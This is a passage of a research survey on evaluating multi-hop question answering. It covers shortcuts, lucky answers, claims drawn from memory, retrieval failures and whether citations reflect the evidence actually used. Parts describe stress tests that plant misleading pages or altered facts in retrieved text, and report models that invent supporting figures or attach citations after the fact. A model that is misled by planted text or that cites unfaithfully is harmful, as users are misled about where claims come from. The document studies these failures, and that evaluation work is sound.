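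XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 in the distractor setting. Of those points, 54.4 remained after the removals and only 17.5 were due to joining facts. The much simpler model published with HotpotQA got about as many points from joining facts, so XLNet's improvement came mostly from better use of shortcuts. As a check, Trivedi and colleagues tested a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time and so could not join facts. Its score was nearly the same with and without the removals, as expected if the test works.

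They also made HotpotQA harder to answer without joining paragraphs. They turned each question into a group of three, one with both supporting paragraphs and two that each lacked one of those paragraphs. A model earned points only if it correctly identified which of the three had enough evidence. XLNet, when trained to succeed without joining paragraphs, had an answer F1 of 59.8 on the original questions and 40.7 on the new version.

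The 17.5 figure is for a 2019 model, and results from the same test on a current model would be hard to interpret. If a model learned in training that the cold war began in 1947, it can connect that fact to India's independence even after the researchers have removed the cold war paragraph. The test would count this as disconnected reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the test unfairly penalises models for using such facts. This was probably a smaller problem for XLNet than it is for models that can answer 40% of HotpotQA from memory.

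Tests of newer models therefore try to remove memory first. Yun and colleagues took MuSiQue questions and rewrote the supporting paragraphs with invented names, so that the correct answer was no longer one that a model could remember. They then added decoy paragraphs that led through similar steps to a wrong answer of the same type. Exact match fell at both stages:

| Text supplied | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
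|---|---|---|
| Original supporting paragraphs | 59.08 | 34.96 |
| Paragraphs with invented names | 50.86 | 24.77 |
| Invented names and decoys | 47.74 | 19.30 |
| Question only | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The decoys lowered Gemini's remaining score by about 6% and Qwen's by about 22%. A model that picked any answer of the right type would have lost much more, so neither model seems to have relied mainly on that shortcut. But the decoys describe different relationships from those in the question, which gives models another way to rule them out. The paper's main results also list Gemini's score with the decoys as 44.27%, which would make its drop about 13% rather than 6%.

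The larger drop from the invented names may be only partly due to lost memory. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that rewriting a passage can change its sentence structure, the position of the evidence and the reasoning needed, so the new question may be harder.

HotpotQA itself also provides some indirect evidence. Kim and colleagues' system splits a question only if it can't answer from the first passages it retrieves. It split 10.7% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 45.2% for MuSiQue and 48.6% for 2WikiMultiHopQA. Kim and colleagues think this reflects HotpotQA's shortcuts and simpler questions. Another reason could be that one search often finds both paragraphs, especially for comparison questions.

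A model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands could take a shortcut, linking the tower directly to Paris without first identifying France. However, an answer that looks like a shortcut may still involve the intermediate step. *CaKE* (2025) tested apparent shortcuts in Llama 3 8B by editing the first fact stored in the model, such as the country where the tower stands. In about 65% of cases, the final answer changed to match the edited fact, so the model had used the intermediate step. The other 35% could be real shortcuts or edits that didn't fully work.

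### Luck

Some HotpotQA questions have only two plausible answers. Joren and colleagues list "Which band has more members, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie?" as a question that a model may get right by chance. Suppose that a system has enough evidence for a share *s* of such questions, answers all of those correctly, and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2.

With *s* at 70%, accuracy is 85%, and 15 of every 85 correct answers are lucky. The explanation for a lucky answer may be false. For example, a system comparing the sizes of two bands can name the right one after making up the number of members in each.

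Other questions have more possible answers, but general knowledge can help a model guess the right one. *DeclineCraft* (2026) asked models about web pages newer than the training data of GPT-OSS 120B, without letting them search. GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8%, the highest of any model. *DeclineCraft* concludes that the model guessed correctly from older, general knowledge of the subject.

Bronder's puzzles each leave one decisive value out of a table, which makes it possible to tell a lucky answer from a supported one. The instructions stated that a missing value was unknown, not false, and that the model, Qwen3-32B, could look it up with one tool call. In one run, the model wrote that the missing value could change whether a second candidate qualified. It then rejected that candidate because it couldn't confirm the value, and gave the other candidate as the established answer.

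In the 64 cases that needed evidence, the model's first answers divided as follows:

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 43 | 11 |
| Wrong | 0 | 10 |

The model answered 54 of 64 questions correctly (84%), but only 43 of its answers (67%) were both correct and supported. Training that rewards only correct answers would reward the 11 unsupported ones as much as the 43 supported ones.

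Bronder then added a program that checked each answer for support without knowing the correct answer. The program filled in every possible value for the missing entry and worked out the answer each time. If the results differed, an answer given without looking up the value was unsupported. In the 21 cases where this happened, the program requested the value and had the model answer again. The model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept all 11 that had been correct by luck, which now had support. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64, and supported answers from 43 to 64.

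The improvement could have come from giving the model a second chance rather than from the evidence. To test this, Bronder ran a larger experiment in which 33 of 512 first responses ended in an unsupported answer. The model continued from each of these answers three times, after tool replies that differed by only one character. It withdrew all 33 answers when the reply contradicted them and kept all 33 when the reply supported them. It changed none when the reply contained no information.

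These results show that evidence can fix unsupported answers, but they don't show how common such answers are elsewhere. Gemma 4 31B used the tool in all 512 of its first responses and never gave an unsupported answer. Even for Qwen, 29 of the 31 prompts that led to an unsupported answer did so in only one of two runs. The method also depends on a short list of possible values, which HotpotQA questions don't have, so an evaluator would need a support judge to find answers that are correct only by luck.

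### Extra content

An explanation can also contain claims that the answer doesn't need. In the invented output about Malfunkshun, the sentence "He had formed Malfunkshun with his brother Kevin" includes an unnecessary detail about Kevin. An evaluator can test for such claims by deleting one and checking whether the passages still lead to the answer. Without the mention of Kevin, the passages still lead to "Malfunkshun" because they identify Wood as the band's singer. In the question about "Married... with Children", however, deleting the unsupported role also deletes the answer.

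Extra content in the explanation often comes from memory too. The answer doesn't depend on this content, so an evaluator has to check the explanation to find it.

In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) split the final responses of web-search agents into names, dates, numbers and other key details, then use a language model to trace each detail to the searches that returned it. If no search returned a detail, they attribute it to prior knowledge. They applied the method to 1,350 runs by five agents on three benchmarks, none of which was HotpotQA. The traced connections, including those between searches, matched human-made ones with an average F1 of 86.0%.

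The researchers also examined runs with correct answers but poor scores for how the agent searched. Some agents had searched more than they needed to. Others had relied on unverified prior knowledge that happened to be correct.

Tracing details this way is less strict than checking whole claims. It would flag "Kevin" in the Malfunkshun output, but it might miss the claim that Andrew Wood formed the band, because his name and the band's name both appear in the retrieved text. Only a judge that checks the relationship between them would catch that claim.

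### Is a true claim from memory harmful?

Counting the claim about Kevin against a system may seem unfair because the claim is true, and for well-known facts that rarely change, this objection is often right. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) found that, without searching, models correctly answered 98.5% to 99.5% of questions about facts they had learned in training. Someone settling a trivia question about a 1980s band loses little by accepting such an answer.

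Adding evidence may not improve accuracy much. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 250 questions about fusion research. Retrieval barely changed its average score, which was 63.2% from memory and 63.9% or 64.5% with literature, depending on which of two retrieval systems was used. The smaller Gemma 4 gained far more, rising from 34.7% to 48.5% or 49.4%.

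Readers usually can't tell which claims a model recalls reliably. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* found that without search, accuracy was only 19% to 39% on questions beyond what the models had learned, largely because the models often declined to answer. With search, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast reached about 83% on these questions. The near-perfect scores therefore apply only to questions the models could already answer, and a fluent explanation can mix facts the model has learned with ones it hasn't.

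Suppose an explanation contains 20 unsupported claims, of which 19 are true. The reader doesn't know which one is false and would have to check all 20 independently. If each claim came with a supporting passage, the reader could check the claim against the passage. Support matters most when someone will act on the claim, for example by changing a dose of medicine. It also matters when the claim has to come from a particular source. A customer asking about a shop's refund policy needs that shop's policy, not a statement that is true of most shops.

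A model's memory also goes out of date. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) lists cut-off dates that include January 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.4. A passage can be outdated too, like the one about Malfunkshun's only album, but a reader can check the passage's date.

In harder searches, unsupported details can be a sign that the answer is wrong. Sang and colleagues found that agents that relied less on prior knowledge were more likely to be correct. This doesn't prove that relying on prior knowledge caused the errors, because agents may fall back on it when a question is difficult and their searches fail.

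When its passages lack a true fact, a system can still include the fact and label it as general knowledge, so that the reader knows to check it, or it can search for a source.

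## How can an answer be wrong when the evidence was found?

A system can find both HotpotQA paragraphs and still give an answer that does not match the reference. An accuracy score doesn't show whether the fault lies in the search, the reading, the reasoning or the scoring. On the Malfunkshun question, the possible failures look like this:

| What happened | Example |
|---|---|
| A needed passage never reached the system | The agent reads about Mother Love Bone but never finds the article on *Return to Olympus*. |
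| The system had the passage but not the fact | The search tool cuts off the article on *Return to Olympus* before the sentence about Andrew Wood. |
| The system read the facts but combined them wrongly | The agent confuses Stone Gossard with Wood and answers "Pearl Jam". |
| The answer was right but worded differently | The agent answers "the band Malfunkshun", which fails exact match. |

In *Doctor-RAG*, Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a model to diagnose failed answers. The model first checks whether the answer is right apart from its wording. If not, it checks whether the retrieved text was sufficient, and it looks for a fault in the search only if the text was insufficient. The researchers then tried to repair each failure, across three agents and three datasets including HotpotQA. The repairs produced an exact match for 39.5% of the wording failures and 24.1% of the reasoning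 errors, but for under 18% of the failures with missing evidence.

### Evidence that the model never read

A passage can be missing because the search tool could not return it or because the agent never searched for it. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but an agent may decide it was William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and use its remaining searches to look up Nell's marriage, even though the search tool could have returned the right passage.

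Wei and colleagues gave an agent a checklist of unanswered sub-questions and left its search tool unchanged. On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, the number of wrong answers labelled as missing evidence fell from 383 to 274, but the total number of wrong answers fell only from 577 to 572. Part of the drop in missing-evidence errors comes from how Wei and colleagues labelled them. When the agent with the checklist ticked off a sub-question too early, they called it a reasoning error even if a passage was missing. The agent without the checklist left no such record, so the same mistake was usually labelled as missing evidence.

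An agent can also find a passage and not open it. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026), the search tool returned short snippets, so the agent had to open a passage to read it in full. With its reasoning set to minimal, GPT-5 mini answered 215 of 1,000 HotpotQA questions without opening anything. A model judge marked 58.1% of those answers correct. When Roh and Han made the agent open at least one passage before answering the same questions, the figure rose to 73.0%. An evaluator who looked only at the search results would have blamed many of these errors on reasoning.

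### Passages without the needed fact

In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) check the evidence at each hop, or step in the chain. The Malfunkshun question has two hops, first finding who died just before "Apple" came out and then finding which band he had been in before. At each hop, GPT-4.1 mini judged whether all the passages retrieved so far were enough to answer that hop's sub-question, without seeing the expected answer.

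People agreed with this judge on 92% of 200 examples, 100 from each class, which gives a kappa of 0.840. In 12 of the 16 disagreements, the judge rejected evidence that people accepted, so it probably overstates how often facts are missing. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.840 for the judge that marks its final answers, but the details it gives fit only the evidence judge.

On MuSiQue, Mo and colleagues report that the agent had the labelled passage but not the needed fact at 27.3% of hops. They also write that this failure stays at around 9% at every hop depth. Both figures can't describe the same count, because groups that are all near 9% can't average 27.3%. The paper contains two counts:

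| | Passage found at that hop | Passage found over several hops |
|---|---|---|
| Passage and fact present | 2,677 | 2,690 |
| Passage present, fact missing | 598 (9.3%) | 1,749 (27.3%) |
| Passage missing | 3,129 | 1,962 |
| Total hops | 6,404 | 6,401 |

The 9% is consistent with the first count. The second count is hard to explain because it adds 1,164 hops at which the agent had the passage, but raises the number of hops with both the passage and the fact by only 13. In the first count, the judge found the fact at 82% of the hops where the agent had the passage. Finding a passage one search earlier shouldn't change whether it contains the fact, so the second count may include passages that belonged to a different hop or that the agent found only later.

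The choice of count affects the main conclusion. Mo and colleagues attribute 47% of failed hops to missing facts, which would mean that nearly half of the failures would remain however good the search tool was. Under the first count, missing facts account for 598 of 3,727 failed hops, or 16%.

On 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions, the rate was 3.1% with keyword search and 4.5% with a search tool that compares meanings. These figures appear beside the narrower MuSiQue counts, so the 3% on HotpotQA should probably be compared with 9% on MuSiQue, not 27%. *π-CoT* (2025), which describes a system that turns passages into facts for a logic program, also reports a lower failure rate on HotpotQA than on MuSiQue. Even when it had retrieved the labelled passages, the system failed to extract a needed fact at a rate of 0.12 on HotpotQA and 0.34 on MuSiQue.

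Searching the retrieved text for the expected answer can overstate how often the text supports that answer. The expected intermediate answer appeared in the retrieved text for 59.8% of the MuSiQue hops, but the judge found enough evidence for only 49.1%.

Sometimes the agent reads a passage that contains the needed fact but does not record it. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 wrong MuSiQue answers from an agent that takes notes on what it reads. In 16 cases, the notes left out a needed fact. For one question about a film director's date of birth, the passage gave the director's name and birth year, but the agent noted only the name.

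### Wrong after reading both paragraphs

Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, tested what happens once a model has the text. Their agent sees the titles of a question's ten paragraphs and opens up to six. The same model then answers in a fresh call that contains only the question and the text the agent read, without its earlier reasoning. The results on 1,000 HotpotQA questions were:

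| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.3% | 58.8% |
| No exact match, both paragraphs read | 28.6% | 19.2% |
| No exact match, a paragraph missing | 17.1% | 22.0% |
| Answer F1 | 72.64 | 74.05 |

The 28.6% and 19.2% are shares of all 1,000 questions, so the failure rates among questions with full evidence are higher. Haiku read 83.75% of the 2,000 supporting paragraphs and missed the other 325. At most 325 questions had a paragraph missing, if each missed paragraph belonged to a different question. At least 171 did, because that many failed with a paragraph missing. Haiku therefore read both paragraphs for between 675 and 829 questions, and it failed on 286 of these, or 34% to 42%. The same calculation gives 25% to 34% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

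However, an answer can fail exact match without being wrong. Exact matches have an F1 of 1, so the averages imply that Haiku's other answers had a mean F1 of about 0.40 and GPT-4.1 Mini's about 0.37, which means many of them shared words with the reference. Across Diehl and Lim's three datasets, answers that failed exact match had a mean F1 of about 0.34 when the model had read all the evidence and 0.21 when it had not. Wording problems are probably more common among the failures with full evidence.

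F1 doesn't fully correct for wording either. *MAR* (2025), a paper on agents that debate their answers, gives the HotpotQA question "Woman's Era and Naj are what kind of magazines?" The reference is "fortnightly women interest magazine", and the system answered "women's interest magazines" in all five attempts. HotpotQA's official script gives this answer an F1 of 0.29 because only "interest" matches; "womens" doesn't match "women", and "magazines" doesn't match "magazine". The paper, however, suggests that F1 would accept the answer. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reports that false rejections also occur because some HotpotQA references begin with a preposition that a correct answer may omit.

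A model judge can avoid many of these rejections. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025), an expert checked a judge's verdicts on HotpotQA answers. Of the answers the judge accepted, 98.89% agreed with the reference, and it rejected none that did. The judge in *Causal Memory Policy* was less dependable, giving accuracies between 30% and 38% when it marked the same 50 responses 20 times. With a model judge, Roh and Han report HotpotQA accuracy of 79.6% for GPT-5 mini at minimal reasoning and 90.8% at medium. Those figures come from a different model and a different search task, so wording explains only part of the gap between them and Diehl and Lim's 54% to 59%. Diehl and Lim score answers only by exact match and F1, so the share that was wrong after full reading must be below their figures, by an unknown amount.

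Some of the errors are clearly real. One 2WikiMultiHopQA question asks who the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham, was. The passages name Eleanor de Bohun as his mother and Mary de Bohun as Eleanor's sister. An agent using Reflexion, a method that retries after written self-criticism, read both facts and answered "Eleanor" in all five attempts. In a separate run of Diehl and Lim's own system, the agent's answer was also wrong when it stopped reading, but the fresh call gave the right one, Mary.

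A larger comparison suggests that this happens often. When the agent had to search all of Wikipedia for the HotpotQA questions, GPT-4.1 Mini submitted an answer during the search in 909 cases. Those answers had an F1 of 43.62, and the fresh call raised it to 64.83, gaining 254 exact matches and losing 33. The fresh call used only the text already collected, so new evidence can't explain the gain, but better wording may explain some of it because the prompt was different.

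Supplying the missing text corrects only some wrong answers. When Diehl and Lim added the missing paragraph in 391 HotpotQA failures and asked again, only 114 answers (29%) became exact matches. Other systems show a similar pattern. *SupportChain* (2026) reports that for most wrong HotpotQA answers from a single run, the model had all the needed passages. *PRISM* (2025) reports that retrieval was complete for about 53% of failed answers on MuSiQue and 33% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, also judged by exact match.

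### A true answer to a different question

An agent can also read a true statement, repeat it accurately and be wrong because the statement answers another question. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) provoked this error in *Lazy Grounding*. They rewrote each test question to look almost the same but have a different answer. Then they made ten pages that answered the rewritten question and mixed them into the agent's search results when they asked it the original question.

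One question asks how many newly appointed academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024. The answer is 123, but the search agent Tongyi DeepResearch answered 108, which is the number the added pages gave for 2023. Another question asks how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released between 2000 and 2009. The answer is three, but GPT-5 mini used the figure for 2001 to 2009 and answered two.

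The experiment tested three models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. With the added pages, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. The largest drop was 17.3 points, for Tongyi DeepResearch on the search benchmark xbench, where it gave the nearby answer in 27.0% of runs. Some of those runs might have gone wrong anyway, but the agent also gave the nearby answer in 20.7% of the cases it had got right without the added pages, which is better evidence that the pages misled it. The pages could also help. On BrowseComp+, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one case it used the nearby answer as a clue to the right one.

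Zhang and colleagues had people check 40 of the rewritten questions. All 40 nearby answers were wrong for the original question, but the checkers could confirm only 34 as correct for the rewritten one, so a few pages may have contained false statements. The pages also repeated their answers several times, so this was a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents make the mistake in normal use. The benchmarks did not include HotpotQA, but its distractor paragraphs could mislead a system in a similar way.

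A claim-by-claim check can miss this error completely. Suppose that the agent writes, "The University of Hong Kong appointed 108 new academic staff in 2023. The answer is 108." The result depends on how the evaluator turns the second sentence into a claim:

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| The university appointed 108 new academic staff in 2023. | Yes |
| The answer is 108, read as a repeat of the first claim. | Yes |
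| The answer is 108, read as the number appointed in 2024. | No |

The unsupported-claim rate is 0% under the first reading of the answer and 50% under the second. Under the first reading, the output counts as fully supported even though it is wrong. To catch the error, the evaluator has to combine the final answer with every condition in the original question and check the result as one claim.

The same precaution catches many reasoning errors. For example, an agent that answers only "Eleanor" may be implying that Eleanor de Bohun was Humphrey's aunt, when the evidence supports the claim that she was his mother. If an answer passes this stricter check and is still marked wrong, the most likely causes are its wording, a faulty reference answer, a false source or a mistake by the judge.

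## Does a supported claim show that the system used the evidence?

A passage can fully support a claim even if the system never used it, as the earlier example about Germany's capital illustrated. A support judge only compares the claim with the evidence, so its verdict doesn't show whether the evidence caused the system to make the claim. Suppose one agent takes the answer "Malfunkshun" from the article on *Return to Olympus*, and another remembers the answer and cites the same article. If an evaluator replaced the band's name in the article with an invented one, the first agent would give the invented name and the second would still answer "Malfunkshun".

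Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, turn this into a general argument. For any run, one can construct two agents that take the same steps, see the same results and give the same answer, but react differently to changed evidence. Both agents leave the same record of the original run, so an evaluator cannot tell them apart with any score based only on that record.

Sometimes we can tell from a system's design whether it used the evidence it cites. Some systems write an answer first and then look for documents to cite, and Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. If a system cites passages as it writes, its citations may or may not be faithful.

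A reader checking a single claim only needs to know whether the evidence supports it. Whether the system used that evidence matters more for predicting what the system will do next. For example, a system that answers from memory may keep giving an outdated answer after someone corrects the passage.

### What the tests can show

Researchers test reliance by changing the evidence and running the system again. There are three common changes:

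| Change | If the output changes | If the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a passage | The passage affected the output, perhaps only its wording. | The system may have ignored the passage, or had the same fact from memory or another passage. |
| Alter a fact | If the answer follows the alteration, the system used the altered passage. | The system may have ignored the passage, or read it and rejected the altered fact. |
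| Add misleading text | The added text can sway the answer or the citation. | The system resisted this text, but its real source is still unknown. |

If the system's answer changes to match an altered fact in the passage, that still doesn't fully show how it reached its original answer. In the original run, the passage and the system's memory agreed, so either could have produced the answer.

All three tests also need a control, because a language model may reword its output after any change to its input. Shuffling the passages, for example, shows how much the output varies when the evidence stays the same.

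### Removing a passage

The shortcut test described earlier removed supporting paragraphs to find out whether a model had connected them. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) removed passages to find out which ones an agent needed. For 1,000 HotpotQA development questions, they deleted each passage the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point. They then compared the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns.

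Of 23,322 deletions, 36.9% hurt the run on balance, and the median deletion changed none of the three measures. One question asks for the party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. A passage names Linda Lingle as that governor but doesn't mention a party, so it can't support the answer. The agent still needs the passage to get her name for the next search. But once the agent has read that Lingle was the first Republican governor since 1962, deleting a later passage about her party would make no difference.

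Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave each passage on its own to a fresh model. They report that 35.7% of passages mattered to the agent but didn't help the fresh model. They acknowledge that little can be concluded from this figure alone. Only 3.3% of passages helped the fresh model, so the figure would be 35.6% even if the two measures were unrelated. Deletion also raised the answer's F1 by about two points on average. Many of the effects, good and bad, may therefore come from the search taking a different path by chance.

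Like the fact-removal score, this kind of test can miss reliance when two passages carry the same fact. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the effect in long illustrated documents, where the text often repeats a number from a chart. For each of four models, they used 25 to 32 questions that the model had answered correctly and whose evidence appeared in more than one place. They first hid the place annotators had marked as the evidence, and then every place where they had found the same fact. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct after the first step but not after the second. An evaluator who stopped after the first step would have wrongly concluded that these answers didn't depend on the document.

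Hiding every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on it, but can't show which copy the model read. If passages A and B both state the fact, a model that read either one can still give the answer when one passage is hidden, but not when both are. Between 20% and 53% of answers remained even with every known copy hidden. These may have come from memory, guessing or copies that the researchers missed.

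### ProvenAI's citation and influence scores

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) combines a citation check with a removal test. The system retrieved ten passages from a pool of 509,300 for each of HotpotQA's 7,405 distractor validation questions. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, then wrote an answer with up to two citations. Answer accuracy was 53.53% under a more lenient rule than HotpotQA's exact match, and the mean citation score was 71.55%.

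The citation score is an F1 for article titles. Precision is the share of cited titles that match a supporting article, and recall is the share of supporting articles that the system cited. The official supporting-fact scores also take into account which sentences the system used, but none of these scores checks the explanation.

Faizan and Alharthi infer from the two averages that the model often cited the right articles but answered wrongly, and that it less often answered correctly with poor citations. The averages support only the first inference. If every right answer had perfect citations, the citation scores for wrong answers would have to average 38.8% to match the published figures. If every wrong answer had perfect citations, the scores for right answers would have to average 46.9%. The average for right answers could be anywhere from 46.9% to 100%, so the published figures don't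 show how often a right answer had poor citations.

To measure influence, the system removes one passage and answers again. Let *a* and *C* be the original answer and set of citations, and *a*′ and *C*′ the new ones. The changes in the answer and the citations are

Δ*a* = 1 − (number of words in both *a* and *a*′) / (number of words in either),

Δ*c* = 1 − (number of citations in both *C* and *C*′) / (number of citations in either).

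The influence score is

φ = 0.8 × Δ*a* + 0.2 × Δ*c*.

A score of 0 means that the words and citations stayed the same, and 1 means that the two outputs have nothing in common. The score measures wording rather than meaning, so replacing "Yes" with "Both were American" gives a Δ*a* of 1 because they share no words. A score of 0 doesn't rule out an effect, because, as Faizan and Alharthi point out, losing a passage could lower the probability of a word from 90% to 60% without changing the model's choice of that word.

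The system then labels each passage by comparing its score with a threshold, normally the median score for that question. At least half of the passages therefore normally count as influential, even if their scores barely differ.

Faizan and Alharthi illustrate the labels with the question "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?" The model correctly replied that both were American, and it cited both of the right articles. The removal test gave these labels:

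| Label | Cited? | Influence | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | Yes | At or above the threshold | 1 |
| Hallucinated citation | Yes | Below the threshold | 1 |
| Uncited influential | No | At or above the threshold | 7 |
| Low influence | No | Below the threshold | 1 |

The mean influence score was 0.97, which makes rewording a more likely explanation than the suggested one, that passages about other American filmmakers may have reinforced the answer. No score can exceed 1, so for ten scores to average 0.97, even the lowest must be at least about 0.65. Removing the "hallucinated citation" therefore changed the output a great deal, and it got its label only because most other passages scored even higher. The model is unlikely to have needed nearly all ten passages to answer this question. It probably phrased its answer differently each time a passage was removed, which a control with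 shuffled passages could have confirmed.

Faizan and Alharthi switched off the removal test for the full set of 7,405 questions because it needs about 11 answers per question instead of one. The overall influence score of 0 they list is a placeholder, so the full-set results do not measure reliance. The gap they describe between cited and influential passages is based on the Derrickson example.

### Altering a fact

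*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on HotpotQA and two other question sets. Each system first answered without documents. The researchers then edited one statement in a passage to support a particular wrong answer, for example by replacing one city with another. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a system gave this planted answer, out of those it had answered correctly without documents.

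They compared two instructions. The strict one told systems to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. The soft one told them to prefer their own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts. These are the HotpotQA results, averaged over three positions of the altered fact within the passage:

| Systems | Accuracy with original passages, strict / soft | Misleading rate, strict / soft |
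|---|---|---|
| Seven large models, such as GPT-5.6 | 85.3% / 86.0% | 25.5% / 12.2% |
| Four small open models | 75.1% / 74.1% | 42.7% / 25.3% |
| Four trained search agents | 79.7% / 79.6% | 49.9% / 40.0% |

The instruction changed each group's accuracy with the original passages by at most about a point, but it changed the misleading rate by 10 to 17 points. Accuracy on ordinary passages therefore gives little indication of how a system weighs a passage against its memory. Under the strict instruction, the misleading rate across all 15 systems averaged 41.3% when the altered fact came at the end of the passage and 32.8% when it came in the middle.

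The search agents followed the altered passages most often. They may behave differently in normal use, since Zhou and colleagues turned off live search and supplied the text. The groups are also hard to compare exactly because each system's rate covers only the questions it could already answer.

A low misleading rate doesn't prove that a system ignores its passages, because the system may have read the altered statement and recognised it as false, as the soft instruction requires. Some edits were also faulty. In a human check of 200 HotpotQA edits, 86% supported the planted answer, kept the relation in the question, read naturally and didn't reveal the right answer.

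Relying more on the passages can make a system less accurate. A system that always followed the altered passages would get all of these questions wrong, but a support judge would still pass its answers because the passages support them.

### Adding a few words to another passage

Another test checks whether adding a phrase to a passage can lead a model to cite that passage. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases that Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources, had supported with a citation. They added each phrase to a different passage and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered passage in 12% to 57% of cases, depending on the kind of passage.

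Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still available.

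Khan and Bhuyan tested the model on four question sets, none of them HotpotQA. When they added the words to a passage that the answer hadn't cited, the citation moved for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two of the Wikipedia-based sets, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set drawn from other web pages. These rates can't be compared directly with the 57%, because they used a different model and counted all claims, whether or not the phrase reappeared.

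Khan and Bhuyan also tested the same passages without the planted words, a control that the original test lacked. This control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, 100% of the answers cited the passage somewhere, because the researchers had picked passages that were already cited. The 79% to 90% that cited it after planting is therefore not strong evidence of careless citing.

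A moved citation is harder to interpret. Khan and Bhuyan take it as a sign that the model wrote the answer first and attached a citation afterwards. They acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages may instead be following its instructions, since the altered passage does contain the words. The test also shows how the model chose its citation, but not where it found the answer. The model could have learned the actor's name from the article on Ledger and then picked a citation by matching words.

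Khan and Bhuyan found no clear improvement in three search agents trained from the same model, mainly with rewards for correct answers. They estimate that they would probably have detected a difference of seven points or more. However, they gave the agents fixed passages, so the result might differ when agents run their own searches.

### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li used both removal and alteration to test AI-scientist agents, which write and run code to analyse data. Their test is from another domain, single-cell biology, and has 18 multiple-choice questions, each with a data file. For each question, they made one version of the file without the evidence for the correct answer and another in which the data supported a different option. They recalculated a statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked.

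A correct answer counts towards what they call evidence-grounded accuracy only if the agent also

- changes its answer, or reports that the data can't decide, when the evidence is missing; and
- switches to the newly supported option when the evidence is reversed.

The three agents running Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was only 41%:

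| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% |

Chance variation doesn't explain the drop. Harmless edits, such as shuffling the cells, left 98% of answers unchanged, the same as rerunning the agents. The ranking of the models is less certain, because there were only 18 questions and part of Haiku's lead came from cases where it changed its answer without reporting that evidence was missing.

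Some of the other 54 points come from agents using the data to rule out other options, not from answering from memory. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". An agent that answers by elimination can give the same answer after the direct evidence is removed, even when it has analysed the remaining data. The same could happen on HotpotQA comparison questions, which often name both candidates.

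An agent may also have good reason to distrust data that contradict established biology, but most agents that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. Agents followed biologically ordinary reversals only slightly more often than reversals overall (67% compared with 61%).

Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, so their prior knowledge of the genes was probably one reason they had ignored the reversals.

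The 41% is not an estimate for HotpotQA. Researchers could run a similar test there by replacing the names in the questions and passages with invented ones, as Yun and colleagues did with the MuSiQue passages. A correct answer would then have to come from the passages or a guess. The test would show whether a system can use its evidence, but not whether it does so when the real names let it answer from memory.

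## What do comparisons of agents with similar accuracy show?

Agents with the same accuracy can differ in how much of their output the evidence supports. Few studies have measured both accuracy and support for several agents on HotpotQA. In those studies, and in similar ones on other datasets, part of the difference in support often comes from how much each agent writes, which passages the evaluator kept, or how the judge works.

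### What a fair comparison needs

The agents should answer the same questions, and the evaluator should compare them question by question. If two agents are each right on 80% of the questions, they may both be right on as few as 60%. Comparing support only on the questions both agents got right keeps the result from depending on which questions each agent got wrong.

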